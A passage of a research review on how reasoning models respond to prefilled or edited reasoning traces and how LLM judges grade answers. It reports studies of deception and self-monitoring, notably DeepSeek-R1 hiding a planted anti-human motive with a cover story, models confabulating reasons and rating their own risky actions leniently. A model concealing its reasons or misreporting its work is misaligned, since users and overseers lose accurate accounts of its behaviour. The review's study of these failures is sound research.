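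The useful openings were sometimes plans and sometimes partial results. In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile, and the useful opening defined a losing position and gave a rule for finding the others. In another, three numbers add up to 300, and the opening reduced a long expression to 100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000. A language model labelled 235 of the 494 openings as plans, 234 as partial results and 25 as mixed or unclear. Cheng and colleagues agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked, so the even split is only approximate.

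### Help with problems a model cannot solve

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about giving a model another model's reasoning. They tested each model on questions it had solved at most once in eight tries. They put the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's trace (from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B) at the start of the tested model's thinking block and let the tested model continue.

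On mathematics questions that all ten tested models had failed, no model solved more than 9.2% when given the opening of another model's reasoning. Models solved between 19.7% and 35.0% of the questions they had individually failed, which include easier ones. The average was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the openings already contained the correct answer. Li and Goyal conclude that models cannot use correct guidance to get past their own limits.

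That claim is too strong for some of the results. When R1-Llama-8B received only the first 20% of a trace, it solved 20.8% of the questions it had previously failed, although just 5.4% of those openings contained the answer. A few of these successes could be luck, since a question counted as failed even with one success in eight, but probably not all. With 80% of the trace, R1-Qwen-1.5B solved 43.0% of its questions while 46.2% of the openings contained the answer, so it sometimes failed even when it had been given the correct answer.

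Scores were higher on code, between 36% and 56% on the problems each model had failed. Li and Goyal also tested the models with the thinking block closed after the supplied steps, so that they had to answer at once, much like the forced mode on AIME. Three of the seven models, R1-Qwen-1.5B and two that other teams had trained from it, did no better when they could continue reasoning. The other four scored 7 to 14 points higher when they could continue, which suggests that they built on the steps to some extent.

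Li and Goyal tested whether models had trouble using the guidance because its reasoning was in a style other than their own. They gave models the same kind of guidance on questions the models could already solve every time, and accuracy stayed above 98%. The unfamiliar style therefore did little harm on these questions, but a model could reach that score by ignoring the guidance.

The results differ from those of *Reasoning that Travels* partly because the two studies chose problems and measured success differently. Cheng and colleagues recorded the first success at any length and used every AIME problem, including ones the receiver could often solve. Li and Goyal selected failures, averaged over all lengths and never supplied the last fifth of a trace, where many traces give their answer. Both sets of results are consistent with the receiver gaining a lot when a problem is slightly too hard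 for it and little when the problem is much too hard.

### When several receivers agree

Cheng and colleagues tested agreement among receivers as a signal for stopping the provider early. If several receivers give the same answer from a partial trace, the rest of the trace may be unnecessary. Applying this rule doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

Agreement at a single length was an unreliable signal to stop. On AIME, stopping when two forced receivers first agreed used 51% of the trace, but accuracy was 27 points below the provider's. Requiring four receivers to agree at two successive lengths used 82% of the trace, and accuracy was 1.5 points above the provider's. These percentages exclude the compute used to run the receivers, so the real saving is smaller and may be zero.

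The stricter rule worked largely because it was usually met only after the answer had appeared. With four receivers, 91.7% of the agreements that lasted for two lengths came after this leakage, compared with 66.9% of the agreements at a single length. When the receivers have all read the same stated answer, their agreement does not independently confirm it.

Models given the same reasoning agree more often even when the stated answer has been removed from it. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026, *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*) had a separate model delete every sentence that stated the answer, then put the remaining text in the thinking blocks of five models. On 100 medical calculation questions, the share of model pairs that gave the same answer rose from 25% to as much as 66%. On a second task, which asked for the rule behind a set of examples, agreement rose less, from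 54% to 62%.

Much of the extra agreement in medicine was on wrong answers. No kind of supplied trace brought the five models' average accuracy above 41%. Two models can't agree on a correct answer more often than they are correct, so at least 25 of the 66 points must come from pairs that gave the same wrong answer.

The table shows the models' accuracy on the medical questions, with traces from four of the five providers. Where a model appears as both provider and receiver, it was reading its own trace.

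| Trace supplied, without its answer | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | gpt-oss-20b | QwQ-32B | DAPO 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% | 45% | 36% | 38% |
| From Nemotron 1.5B | 14% | 15% | 24% | 30% | 34% |
| From OpenThinker 7B | 21% | 24% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| From gpt-oss-20b | 26% | 44% | 43% | 40% | 44% |
| From QwQ-32B | 34% | 37% | 39% | 38% | 37% |

gpt-oss-20b's score fell from 45% with an empty thinking block to 24% with the smallest model's reasoning, which suggests that it used the reasoning it was given. OpenThinker 7B's score rose from 18% to 44% when it received reasoning from gpt-oss-20b. With 100 questions, a difference of a few points means little, but these changes were 21 and 26 points.

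Deleting the stated answers from the traces affected Nemotron, the smallest receiver, most. It scored 39% with complete gpt-oss traces and 26% without the answers, so part of its gain came from copying. With traces from the three stronger providers, the other receivers' scores changed by at most 6 points. As in Wang and Wei's deletion test, the last calculation could remain in the trace and reveal the answer.

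Pal and colleagues also found that training a provider can make receivers agree more often without making them more accurate. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model further on medical calculations, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Receivers of its traces then agreed with each other 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their average accuracy went from 30% to 29%. The same training on a Llama model improved both measures. Agreement between receivers is therefore decent evidence that a trace points clearly to one answer, but much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

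### Distracted by the wrong question

Li and Goyal tested 15 open models with reasoning about a different question, which is more disruptive than a weak provider's trace about the right one. They took a question that a model could solve and kept an opening part of its own trace, which could be empty. They then added "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of a trace that the same model had written for another question. A model that continued the inserted reasoning would answer the wrong question.

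On 200 mathematics questions that every model normally solved in all eight attempts, average accuracy fell to 74.9%. The size of the drop varied greatly between models, and a high score on ordinary tests did not protect against it.

| Model | Ordinary mathematics score | Insert at the start | Insert after 60% of the trace | Average over five positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
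| Qwen3-8B | 79.1% | 71.0% | 91.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 32.5% | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5% | 44.0% | 67.0% | 60.6% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 21.0% | 90.5% | 69.8% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 18.0% | 32.5% | 29.3% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 16.5% | 41.0% | 33.4% |

AM-Thinking-32B had the best ordinary score of the 15 models and the second-worst recovery. Inserts from other models' traces had about the same effect, so the result doesn't depend on the distraction being in the model's own style.

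Most models did worst when the insert came first. Reasoning models tend to begin by restating the question, and Li and Goyal suspected that this keeps the later reasoning on track. They repeated the test but always kept the first paragraph of the original trace. This raised R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy with an insert at the start from 21.0% to 74.5%. The restatement added no information, because the question was already in the prompt. It seems to matter that the question also appears in the thinking block, close to the text the model is continuing.

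Training had a large effect on recovery. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The models trained on AM-Thinking's traces recovered worst, as AM-Thinking itself did, even though their training included no wrong traces and they did about as well as the others on ordinary tests. Reinforcement learning afterwards raised their recovery by 15 to 29 points. Li and Goyal's explanation is that training only on successful traces gives a model no examples of how to recover from a failed one. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

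### Spotting a bad thought and escaping it

A model might follow a bad reasoning trace because it cannot tell that the trace is bad. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested identification and recovery separately, using four kinds of unhelpful text on five DeepSeek models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Type of text | What it contains in the example |
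|---|---|
| Uninformative | Filler such as "I know the answer to this", with no reasoning about the question |
| Irrelevant | A solution to a question about photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | A solution for p(6), with a polynomial of degree 3 |
| Incorrect | An attempt at the right question that ends with 1/9 |

First, models were given the question and the text and asked whether the text was, for example, an attempt at this question or at a different one. Most models did well on everything except the incorrect attempts, and larger models generally did better. The models were much worse at recognising the error in an incorrect attempt than at solving the question from scratch.

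Yang and colleagues then put the same text at the start of the model's thinking block and let it continue. Accuracy fell for all four types, by up to 92% of its original level. Irrelevant text was among the most damaging, although the large models had recognised it almost perfectly when asked.

Yang and colleagues read 30 failures and 30 successes of the 70-billion-parameter model after it received the first tenth of an irrelevant trace. In 28 of the failures, it kept working on the irrelevant trace's question. In 29 of the failures, it often stopped to check its work, with phrases like "wait", but it checked only steps within the wrong problem. In 16 of the successes, it identified that it was on the wrong question. In another 9, it went wrong in the thinking block but then solved the right question in the visible answer. The remaining 5 successes were lucky guesses.

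Models that can recognize bad reasoning when asked may fail to recover from it mainly because they don't check for it while writing. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) similarly attributes failed self-correction mainly to poor monitoring during reasoning, based on tests of four open models that were not trained as reasoning models. It also finds that inserting expressions of uncertainty can turn a model away from a wrong path. But poor monitoring doesn't explain every failure, because the same models solved fewer than 40% of cases even when they were told where the error was.

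Yang and colleagues got mixed results from prompting models to reconsider. A general instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" straight after the bad text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect attempts and complete misdirecting ones, but only to about half its normal level.

These tests are severe because the incorrect texts were complete attempts that had reached a wrong answer. Models recover more easily from smaller errors. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give the right final answer after an error in the trace, which is consistent with the low propagation rates Jia and Mu found for single edits on easy problems.

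The effect of a wrong trace also depends on how much of it the receiver gets. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts at AIME 2026 problems by Qwen3-4B, cut each at ten points and had the model continue 16 times from each cut. In the traces the paper shows, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. A receiver given only the early part of a failed trace may therefore still solve the problem.

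### Whether larger models resist better

Larger models were sometimes easier to distract. When given the first tenth of an irrelevant trace, the smallest of Yang and colleagues' DeepSeek models was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. They also found that larger models in two other families were no harder to distract than smaller ones, or were easier to distract. When given complete irrelevant traces, models of all sizes did about equally badly.

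Li and Goyal's results suggest that the position of the inserted text explains much of this. When the insert came at the start, as in Yang and colleagues' tests, accuracy in the Qwen3 family fell from 97.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 32.5% for the 32-billion-parameter one. When it came after 60% of the trace, the difference was much smaller, and the largest of the R1-Qwen models did best. Larger models may be more likely to continue text that opens the thinking block, and less likely to do so once they have written some reasoning of their own.

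Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depend less on their traces, but the traces they damaged were still about the question the model was asked. A larger model can often answer that question without the trace, whereas a trace about an unrelated topic such as photosynthesis can draw it away from the question altogether. Neither result is strong evidence about the leading commercial models, whose thinking outsiders generally cannot prefill. The largest model in these distraction tests had 70 billion parameters.

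## Whether models recognise and report the influence of supplied reasoning

Researchers could ask a model whether supplied reasoning influenced its answer. This would be much less work than editing traces, but it only works if the model can recognise what influenced it and reports it accurately. Experiments have found that models do neither reliably.

### A planted reason to leave out Einstein

Hao and colleagues used 50 requests for lists, such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." Each list had one item that models almost always include, in this case Albert Einstein. They planted an instruction to leave that item out, with a reason, in the model's thinking block, then let the model continue. For Einstein, the plausible reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and the extreme reason was that he was human and the model hated humans.

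They then asked, for example, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" Another model judged whether the reply disclosed the planted reason. A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave that reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of 500 replies.

| Model | Item included, nothing planted | Item included, extreme reason | Item included, plausible reason | Extreme reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
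|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted text clearly changed the lists, but when asked why, the models often gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. Disclosure also varied a lot between questions, with Qwen3-235B disclosing the plausible reason 16% of the time on one question and 99% on another.

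It is less clear that the reasons themselves had much effect. The planted text combined an instruction with a reason, and Hao and colleagues did not test the instruction alone. Qwen3-235B left the item out about equally often with either reason, so it may have followed the instruction and largely ignored the reason. If so, the reply "I had already decided to leave him out" would be fairly accurate, but it would not count as disclosure.

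The disclosure rates may also be too low because of when Hao and colleagues asked the follow-up question. They describe asking it when the item was missing, but they report follow-ups for all 30,000 outputs with planted text. If they asked every time, DeepSeek-R1 often had to explain the absence of an item that was in its list. Counting only the lists without the item could raise its disclosure of plausible reasons from 35.3% to as much as 63% (35.3 / 56.4). For extreme reasons, the same correction raises the rate only from 5.1% to 7%, so models rarely disclosed those either way.

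### Whether the models were hiding the reason

Hao and colleagues conclude that the models conceal what influenced them. But the models may no longer have been able to see the planted text. If the software removed the thinking block after the first answer, a model would have only its visible list and would have to guess why Einstein was missing.

Hao and colleagues don't state whether the thinking block stayed in the context, but their results suggest it did. In one transcript, DeepSeek-R1's thinking after the follow-up question refers to a decision to exclude Einstein out of resentment towards humanity, a reason that had appeared only in the first thinking block. Even Qwen3-8B, which disclosed least, gave the extreme reason in 24 of 100 replies to one question, and it is very unlikely to have guessed such a strange reason that often.

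The DeepSeek-R1 transcript is also the best evidence of concealment. The model wrote "But I can't reveal that irrational bias", planned a cover story about the dates of Einstein's work, and added that "the user must never know". It then gave the cover story in its visible answer. In a second, more ambiguous transcript, the model describes the omission in its thinking as deliberately provocative and works out how to justify it, without mentioning any hatred of humans.

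Two selected transcripts show that concealment can happen, but not how often. Hao and colleagues do not report how many follow-up traces mention the planted reason when the visible reply leaves it out, which would be a better measure.

The setup also encouraged secrecy. In both transcripts, the system message told the model that its thinking was private and that the user could see it only with the model's permission. The planted text described the omission as "my own decision", so a model that continued the text consistently would write as someone with a private grudge. The models disclosed plausible reasons more often than extreme ones, which could be because they were hiding embarrassing motives or because their training discouraged hateful statements.

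Hao and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's internal activations while it explained its lists. For each of three traits (sycophantic, evil and dishonest), they found a direction in the activations by comparing text that showed the trait with text that did not. The strongest alignments between these directions and the activations during the explanations were 0.56 for sycophantic, 0.44 for evil and 0.41 for dishonest. They took this as a sign that the false explanations were systematic.

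This is weak evidence of deception because the figures are the highest found for any item, and Hao and colleagues report no comparison with explanations of ordinary lists. A polite reply to a user who questions an omission might align with the sycophantic direction without being deceptive.

### The same text in three places

In the Lincoln case study, the position of the planted text affected both what the model told the user and how it described the text in its thinking. The study tested one model, DeepSeek-R1, on a single question about important American presidents, and the planted reason was hateful.

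| Where the text was | Who the model's thinking credited | What it told the user |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The user | The user had told it to leave Lincoln out |
| System message | "The assistant's think section" | The list favoured presidents who changed the country's borders or government |
| Thinking block | Itself ("my own decision") | The list emphasised themes such as expansion and reform |

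The model disclosed the influence only when it could attribute the text to the user. Its visible replies were similarly misleading in the other two cases, so a model can leave text out of its explanation even when that text is outside the thinking block.

The phrase "my own decision" came from the planted text, so its reappearance in the model's thinking is weak evidence that the model mistook the text for its own. The result is more informative when the same text appeared in the user's message. The model attributed the decision to the user even though the text said it was not the user's, so the text's position mattered more there than what it said about its author.

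### Noticing an edited trace

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b often fail to notice edits to their reasoning, even when warned that it may have been changed. Researchers told both models that half of the traces would be modified, then edited partly finished traces for mathematics problems. They let the models finish and asked whether anyone had changed the trace.

When the experimenters replaced one sentence in a model's reasoning trace with "I'm a pirate!", DeepSeek-R1 reported a change 42.2% of the time and gpt-oss-120b only 1.4%. When they replaced a sentence with a paraphrase, neither model was much better than chance at picking out the new sentence. The models detected random insertions and deletions more often as the edits became more extensive, but still less than half the time, likely partly because such edits rarely affect the answer and a model can ignore them. It was also hard to get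 gpt-oss-120b to understand that someone could edit its trace, so its low scores may partly reflect confusion about the task.

DeepSeek-R1 was better at noticing text that conflicted with its instructions. In one test, the system message told it to give harmful medical advice and to call out any tampering with its thoughts. The experimenters then inserted a sentence into its thoughts about putting patient safety first. The model flagged the tampering in 38% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 2%. The inserted sentence reduced the share of harmful answers only slightly, from 100% to 92%.

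Conflicting goals can also cause false alarms. When the prompt gave DeepSeek-R1 a reason to answer test questions wrongly, the model reported tampering in 20% of traces that nobody had edited, compared with 0.1% when the prompt gave no such reason. It often became confused about which wrong answer to choose and took the confusion as a sign of tampering. The model seems to have judged partly by whether the text made sense to it, which is an unreliable way to tell whether it wrote the text.

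### Detection and resistance

A model could also resist supplied text without recognising that someone else wrote it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026; not the Wang team that studied invalid worked examples) measured resistance and recognition separately. They changed only the text, and used harmless preferences so that a model would not reject the text simply because it was dangerous.

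Wang and colleagues asked questions with two options, such as independent or blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept it only if the model always made the same choice. They then supplied text that argued for the other option, as unfinished thinking, the start of a visible answer or a complete earlier reply. They recorded whether the model went back to its usual choice (resistance) and whether it answered "not me" when asked if someone else had written any of its text (detection).

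Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on the type, and never flagged its own text as inserted. It did best on supplied thinking. Outsiders can't prefill Claude's real thinking, so Wang and colleagues put a marked thinking passage in the visible reply, which did not truly test the thinking block. With the most effective prompting they tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the supplied thinking, so the lower figures partly reflect how they asked the question.

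A model's statement about who wrote a passage is a poor guide to whether the passage affected it. After supplied thinking, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference 48.6% of the time, but in about half of those cases it still claimed that the supplied text was its own. When the supplied text was the start of a visible answer, the model recognised it as foreign but followed it anyway in 28% of cases, and resisted it without recognising it in 12%.

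Models seem to identify their own reasoning partly by its style, but whether they resist supplied reasoning depends more on what it argues for. All eight models that Wang and colleagues tested were much more likely to move away from text that opposed their usual preference than from text that supported it.

Other tests in the same study show that a question about authorship can easily measure something other than whether a model recognises its own work. When asked about attempts to fix software problems, GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied making almost all the attempts, including most of its own successful ones. In one set of transcripts, the evaluation software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 gave the tags as a reason for thinking the text was not its own.

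A high detection rate can be misleading without a comparison. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of supplied transcripts in which an AI system had behaved badly. Wang and colleagues had no similar transcripts that Opus 4.5 had written, so they could not tell whether it recognised that it had not written the text or would disown any transcript showing bad behaviour.

### Whether the model meant to say it

A model could decide whether it wrote a passage by rereading it and judging whether it would have written it, or by using what remains of its internal state from just before the passage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested the second possibility by changing both the text and the internal state of Claude models.

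Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the pattern of internal values associated with bread while the model processed the original sentence. The visible conversation up to the question was the same, but the model now more often said it had meant to say "bread". It also made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

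This did not work if Lindsey added the pattern after the prefilled reply, and a pattern matching the prefilled word worked better than one for a random word. The model's claim about what it had intended therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on how plausible the word was.

This is good evidence that some models can use such information, but not that they use it reliably. In a separate test, Lindsey added a concept to Opus 4.1's internal values and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, the model detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, although it had no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Both tests used single concepts, which are much simpler than a long reasoning trace.

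In Lindsey's test, the model invented a reason even though it had no written record of the injected concept to hide. A false explanation, in the Einstein experiment or elsewhere, is therefore not enough to show that a model knows the true one.

### When only the internal state changes

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, changed a model's internal state without changing the request. Ou recorded the model's internal values when it was about to write a haiku about one topic, such as a quark, then added the part of those values specific to that topic while the model processed the request "Write a haiku about a cellphone."

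The study tested six open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on eight pairs of topics. The models named the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic when asked to quote the request word for word. Ou could reliably score the haikus from four of the models, and 95 of those 96 haikus were about the injected topic.

Warnings in the prompt hardly helped. Even when the prompt repeated that the user had asked for a haiku about a cellphone, only 3% of the haikus were about the requested topic alone. In 29% of the traces with a warning, one 7-billion-parameter model invented a story to explain the conflict, for example that the user had first asked for one topic and then corrected themselves. In the others, it asserted the injected topic.

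Ou interprets this as a model defending a false belief about its request. The model's story may be more reasonable than that. If the edit makes the model register "quark" where the prompt says "cellphone", it has two topics to reconcile and could sensibly guess that the user changed their mind. Ou tested this objection by placing the request and the warning before the edited part of the prompt. The model still quoted the injected topic for seven of the eight pairs, so it had not simply misread an edited word, although eight pairs is a small sample.

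The influence of written text was much easier to correct than that of an internal edit. In a comparison without the edit, the prompt openly asked for the other topic, and a warning then named the original one. The 7-billion-parameter model followed the warning for six of the eight pairs. Ou's main result is therefore poor evidence about supplied reasoning, which stays in the context where the model can reread it.

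Ou's models never seemed to notice the edit, whereas Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed an injected concept. Ou's explanation is that Lindsey added a concept but left the input intact, so the model could compare the two, while the haiku edit changed the model's record of the request itself. The Claude models were also probably more capable than Ou's small open models, which could also explain the difference, and neither study separates the two explanations.

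### The same error as the model's own or someone else's

If models treat text differently when it appears to be their own, an error should affect them differently in their own reply than in a user's message. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* on 14 open models that were not trained as reasoning models. The models either responded to a user's message containing an error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, or continued a reply that Tsui had started with the same error.

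Tsui measures the difference with a "blind spot" score:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot would be 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The models' actual average was 64.5%. They often failed to correct an error in their own reply that they could correct when it came from the user.

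Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, a larger effect than Yang and colleagues got from a similar phrase with reasoning models. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training. In most of the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, at least half of the responses contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical response contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

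The experiment doesn't show that the models believed they had made the error. A model starts a new reply after an error in the user's message but continues the same reply after an error in its own, and it may disagree more readily at the start of a reply than halfway through. Tsui therefore limits the claim to the text's role in the conversation rather than its authorship.

The effect was also much smaller for errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models probably don't know how to correct many of their natural errors, whoever appears to have made them.

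In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions and code. The models rated work more favourably when it was in their own turn than when the same work was in a user's message. In one test, the models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated whether each fix was correct. When the fixes were in a user's message, a working fix had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a failing one. This fell to 92% when the fix was in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model gave its rating in the same turn as the fix.

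Some individual ratings changed much more. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 when the action was in a user's message, and 0 when it was in the model's own turn. Large changes in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

Telling a model that it had written the work had little effect. As in the Lincoln case, the position of the text mattered more than a statement about who was responsible for it. But position alone did not produce the full bias. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was strongest for work the model had just generated, and weak or absent when they placed work by people or other models in its turn.

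The errors in Tsui's study were also supplied from outside, yet their position had a large effect. The tasks may explain the difference. Khullar and colleagues asked models for a rating, which directs them to check the work, while Tsui's models had to notice the error without being asked. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that models were better at recognising a bad trace when asked than at escaping it while reasoning.

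Developers who want a model to review its own work should test it on work it has just produced. If they prefill the model's turn with someone else's code, they may overestimate how strictly it will review its own.

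## Judging answers with and without the reasoning visible

A model may rate the same work differently depending on whose turn it appears in. A judge's verdict can also depend on whether it sees the reasoning behind an answer. Experimenters can measure this second effect by having a judge grade the same answers twice, once with the reasoning hidden and once with it visible.

Tu and colleagues made this comparison in a paper for ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning and the answers. Up to ten models judged them. Tu and colleagues classed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong judges, based on their size and accuracy on factual questions. The weak judges were Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

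The questions came from four sets, with 500 from each: Natural Questions, whose answers are single facts; HotpotQA, whose answers combine several facts; GSM8K, a set of math word problems; and MATH500, a set of competition math problems. A separate model decided whether each answer was right by comparing it with the reference answer. The judges saw no reference answer and replied only "certain" or "uncertain".

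### Verdicts on factual questions

Qwen3-8B got 23.2% of the Natural Questions right. The table shows how six judges graded its answers, first with the reasoning hidden and then with it visible. Tu and colleagues report the acceptance and agreement figures. The three columns between them are calculated by dividing the accepted wrong answers by 76.8% and the rejected right answers by 23.2%.

| Judge | Answers accepted | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy | Reported agreement with the key |
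|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 67% → 55% | 58.2% → 33.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.4% → 79.0% | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% | 68% → 60% | 54.0% → 41.4% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 32.2% → 63.6% | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% | 78% → 64% | 79.4% → 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 79% → 77% | 74.0% → 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 73% → 76% | 63.4% → 76.2% |
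| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 81% → 74% | 75.8% → 84.0% |

The weak judges mostly behaved as the persuasion view predicts. Qwen3-8B accepted half of the wrong answers without the reasoning and almost all of them with it. Seeing the reasoning switched it from rejecting to accepting a wrong answer on 34.0% of all questions, but the share of all questions on which it accepted a wrong answer rose by only 27.6 points, from 38.2% to 65.8%. The reasoning must therefore have helped on about 6% of questions, where Qwen3-8B switched from accepting a wrong answer to rejecting it.

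One misleading trace is about who the girl is in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns". It gives the wrong album for the song, then introduces a guess, "I believe her name is Amanda Kessel", which the rest of the trace takes as fact. The reference answer is Lisa Stelly. Nothing later in the trace contradicts the mistake, so a judge that doesn't know the answer will find the trace consistent.

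Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted in the opposite way. Its agreement with the answer key rose, but its balanced accuracy fell, because agreement depends on how many of the answers are right:

agreement = (share right × recall) + (share wrong × (1 − false acceptance rate))

- With the reasoning hidden, this is 0.232 × 0.905 + 0.768 × 0.714 = 0.758.
- With the reasoning visible, it is 0.232 × 0.560 + 0.768 × 0.924 = 0.840.

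Wrong answers account for more than three quarters of the score, so a stricter judge scores better almost regardless of how it judges the right ones. A judge that rejected every answer would reach 76.8% agreement, higher than Claude's score with the reasoning hidden. If half of the answers had been right and Claude had made errors at the same rates, its agreement would have been 74% instead of 81%.

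Claude accepted fewer wrong answers (29 of 384 instead of 110) but rejected more right ones (51 of 116 instead of 11). Someone who considers false acceptances much worse than false rejections might still prefer the stricter judge.

The instructions may have encouraged this strictness, since they told the judges to say "certain" only if they were sure. Traces about half-remembered facts contain a lot of doubt. In one, Qwen3-8B gives 1958 as the year Toyota first came to the United States but mentions that some sources give 1957, which is the reference answer. A judge that reads many such traces has good reason to reply "uncertain", even when the answer is right.

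DeepSeek-V3.1's balanced accuracy rose from 73% to 76%, but with only 116 right answers this could easily be chance. On HotpotQA, its false rejection rate rose from 38% to 68% and its balanced accuracy fell from 73% to 62%. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on HotpotQA also fell, from 79% to 73%. Tu and colleagues describe strong judges as more selective when they see the reasoning. On these two sets, that largely means the judges reject more answers, both right and wrong.

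### When most answers are right

On GSM8K, lenient judges score well instead, because most of the answers are correct. Qwen3-8B answered 94.0% of the problems correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have reached 94.0% agreement. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, seeing the reasoning raised its agreement from 75.2% to 94.6% but lowered its balanced accuracy from about 68% to about 57%. It accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12, and rejected only 1 of the 470 right ones, down from 112.

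Hiding the reasoning clearly made the judge worse at recognizing correct solutions here too, and it rejected almost a quarter of them. Judges can similarly lose recall when they grade agents' work without seeing the agents' reasoning. But GSM8K had only 30 wrong answers, too few to estimate precisely how many more wrong answers the judge accepts when it sees the reasoning.

The MATH500 results show the effect of the base rate most directly. The generator solved 84.8% of the 500 problems. On the full set, Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 85.0% to 86.6% when it saw the reasoning. On a balanced subset of 70 right and 70 wrong answers, where agreement equals balanced accuracy, agreement fell from 67.9% to 57.9%.

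Five of the six judges did worse on the balanced subset with the reasoning visible. Qwen3-14B lost the most, falling from 80.0% to 56.4%, while GPT-4o fell from 95.7% to 90.0%. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude lost about two points or less. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 52.9% to 63.6%, but its figures are hard to trust. With the reasoning visible, it accepted 49 of the 70 wrong answers in the balanced subset but only 25 of the 76 in the full set, so the two results cannot come from the same verdicts.

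Reports on verifiers, the judges that supply the reward when developers train a model, can have the same problem with denominators. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a language-model verifier that accepted 168 wrong solutions to MATH500 problems and rejected 81 right ones. It gives these as "marginal rates" of 33.6% and 16.2%, meaning shares of all 500 solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier research, quotes the same percentages as false positives and false negatives.

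The verifier's actual error rates must be higher. At least 81 of the solutions were right, so at most 419 were wrong, and the verifier accepted at least 40% of the wrong ones (168/419). Likewise, it rejected at least 24% of the right ones (81/332). The review concludes that model-based verifiers generally lean towards accepting, but it also cites one that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

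### When another model wrote the reasoning

The difference between weak and strong judges depends on whose reasoning they see. The table shows the share of Natural Questions answers that each of four judges accepted, again with the reasoning hidden and then visible.

| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-8B | Answers by Qwen3-14B | Answers by Qwen3-32B | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 59.8% → 90.8% | 63.8% → 93.6% | 46.6% → 94.2% |
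| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 45.2% → 51.8% | 51.8% → 56.8% | 52.8% → 91.6% |
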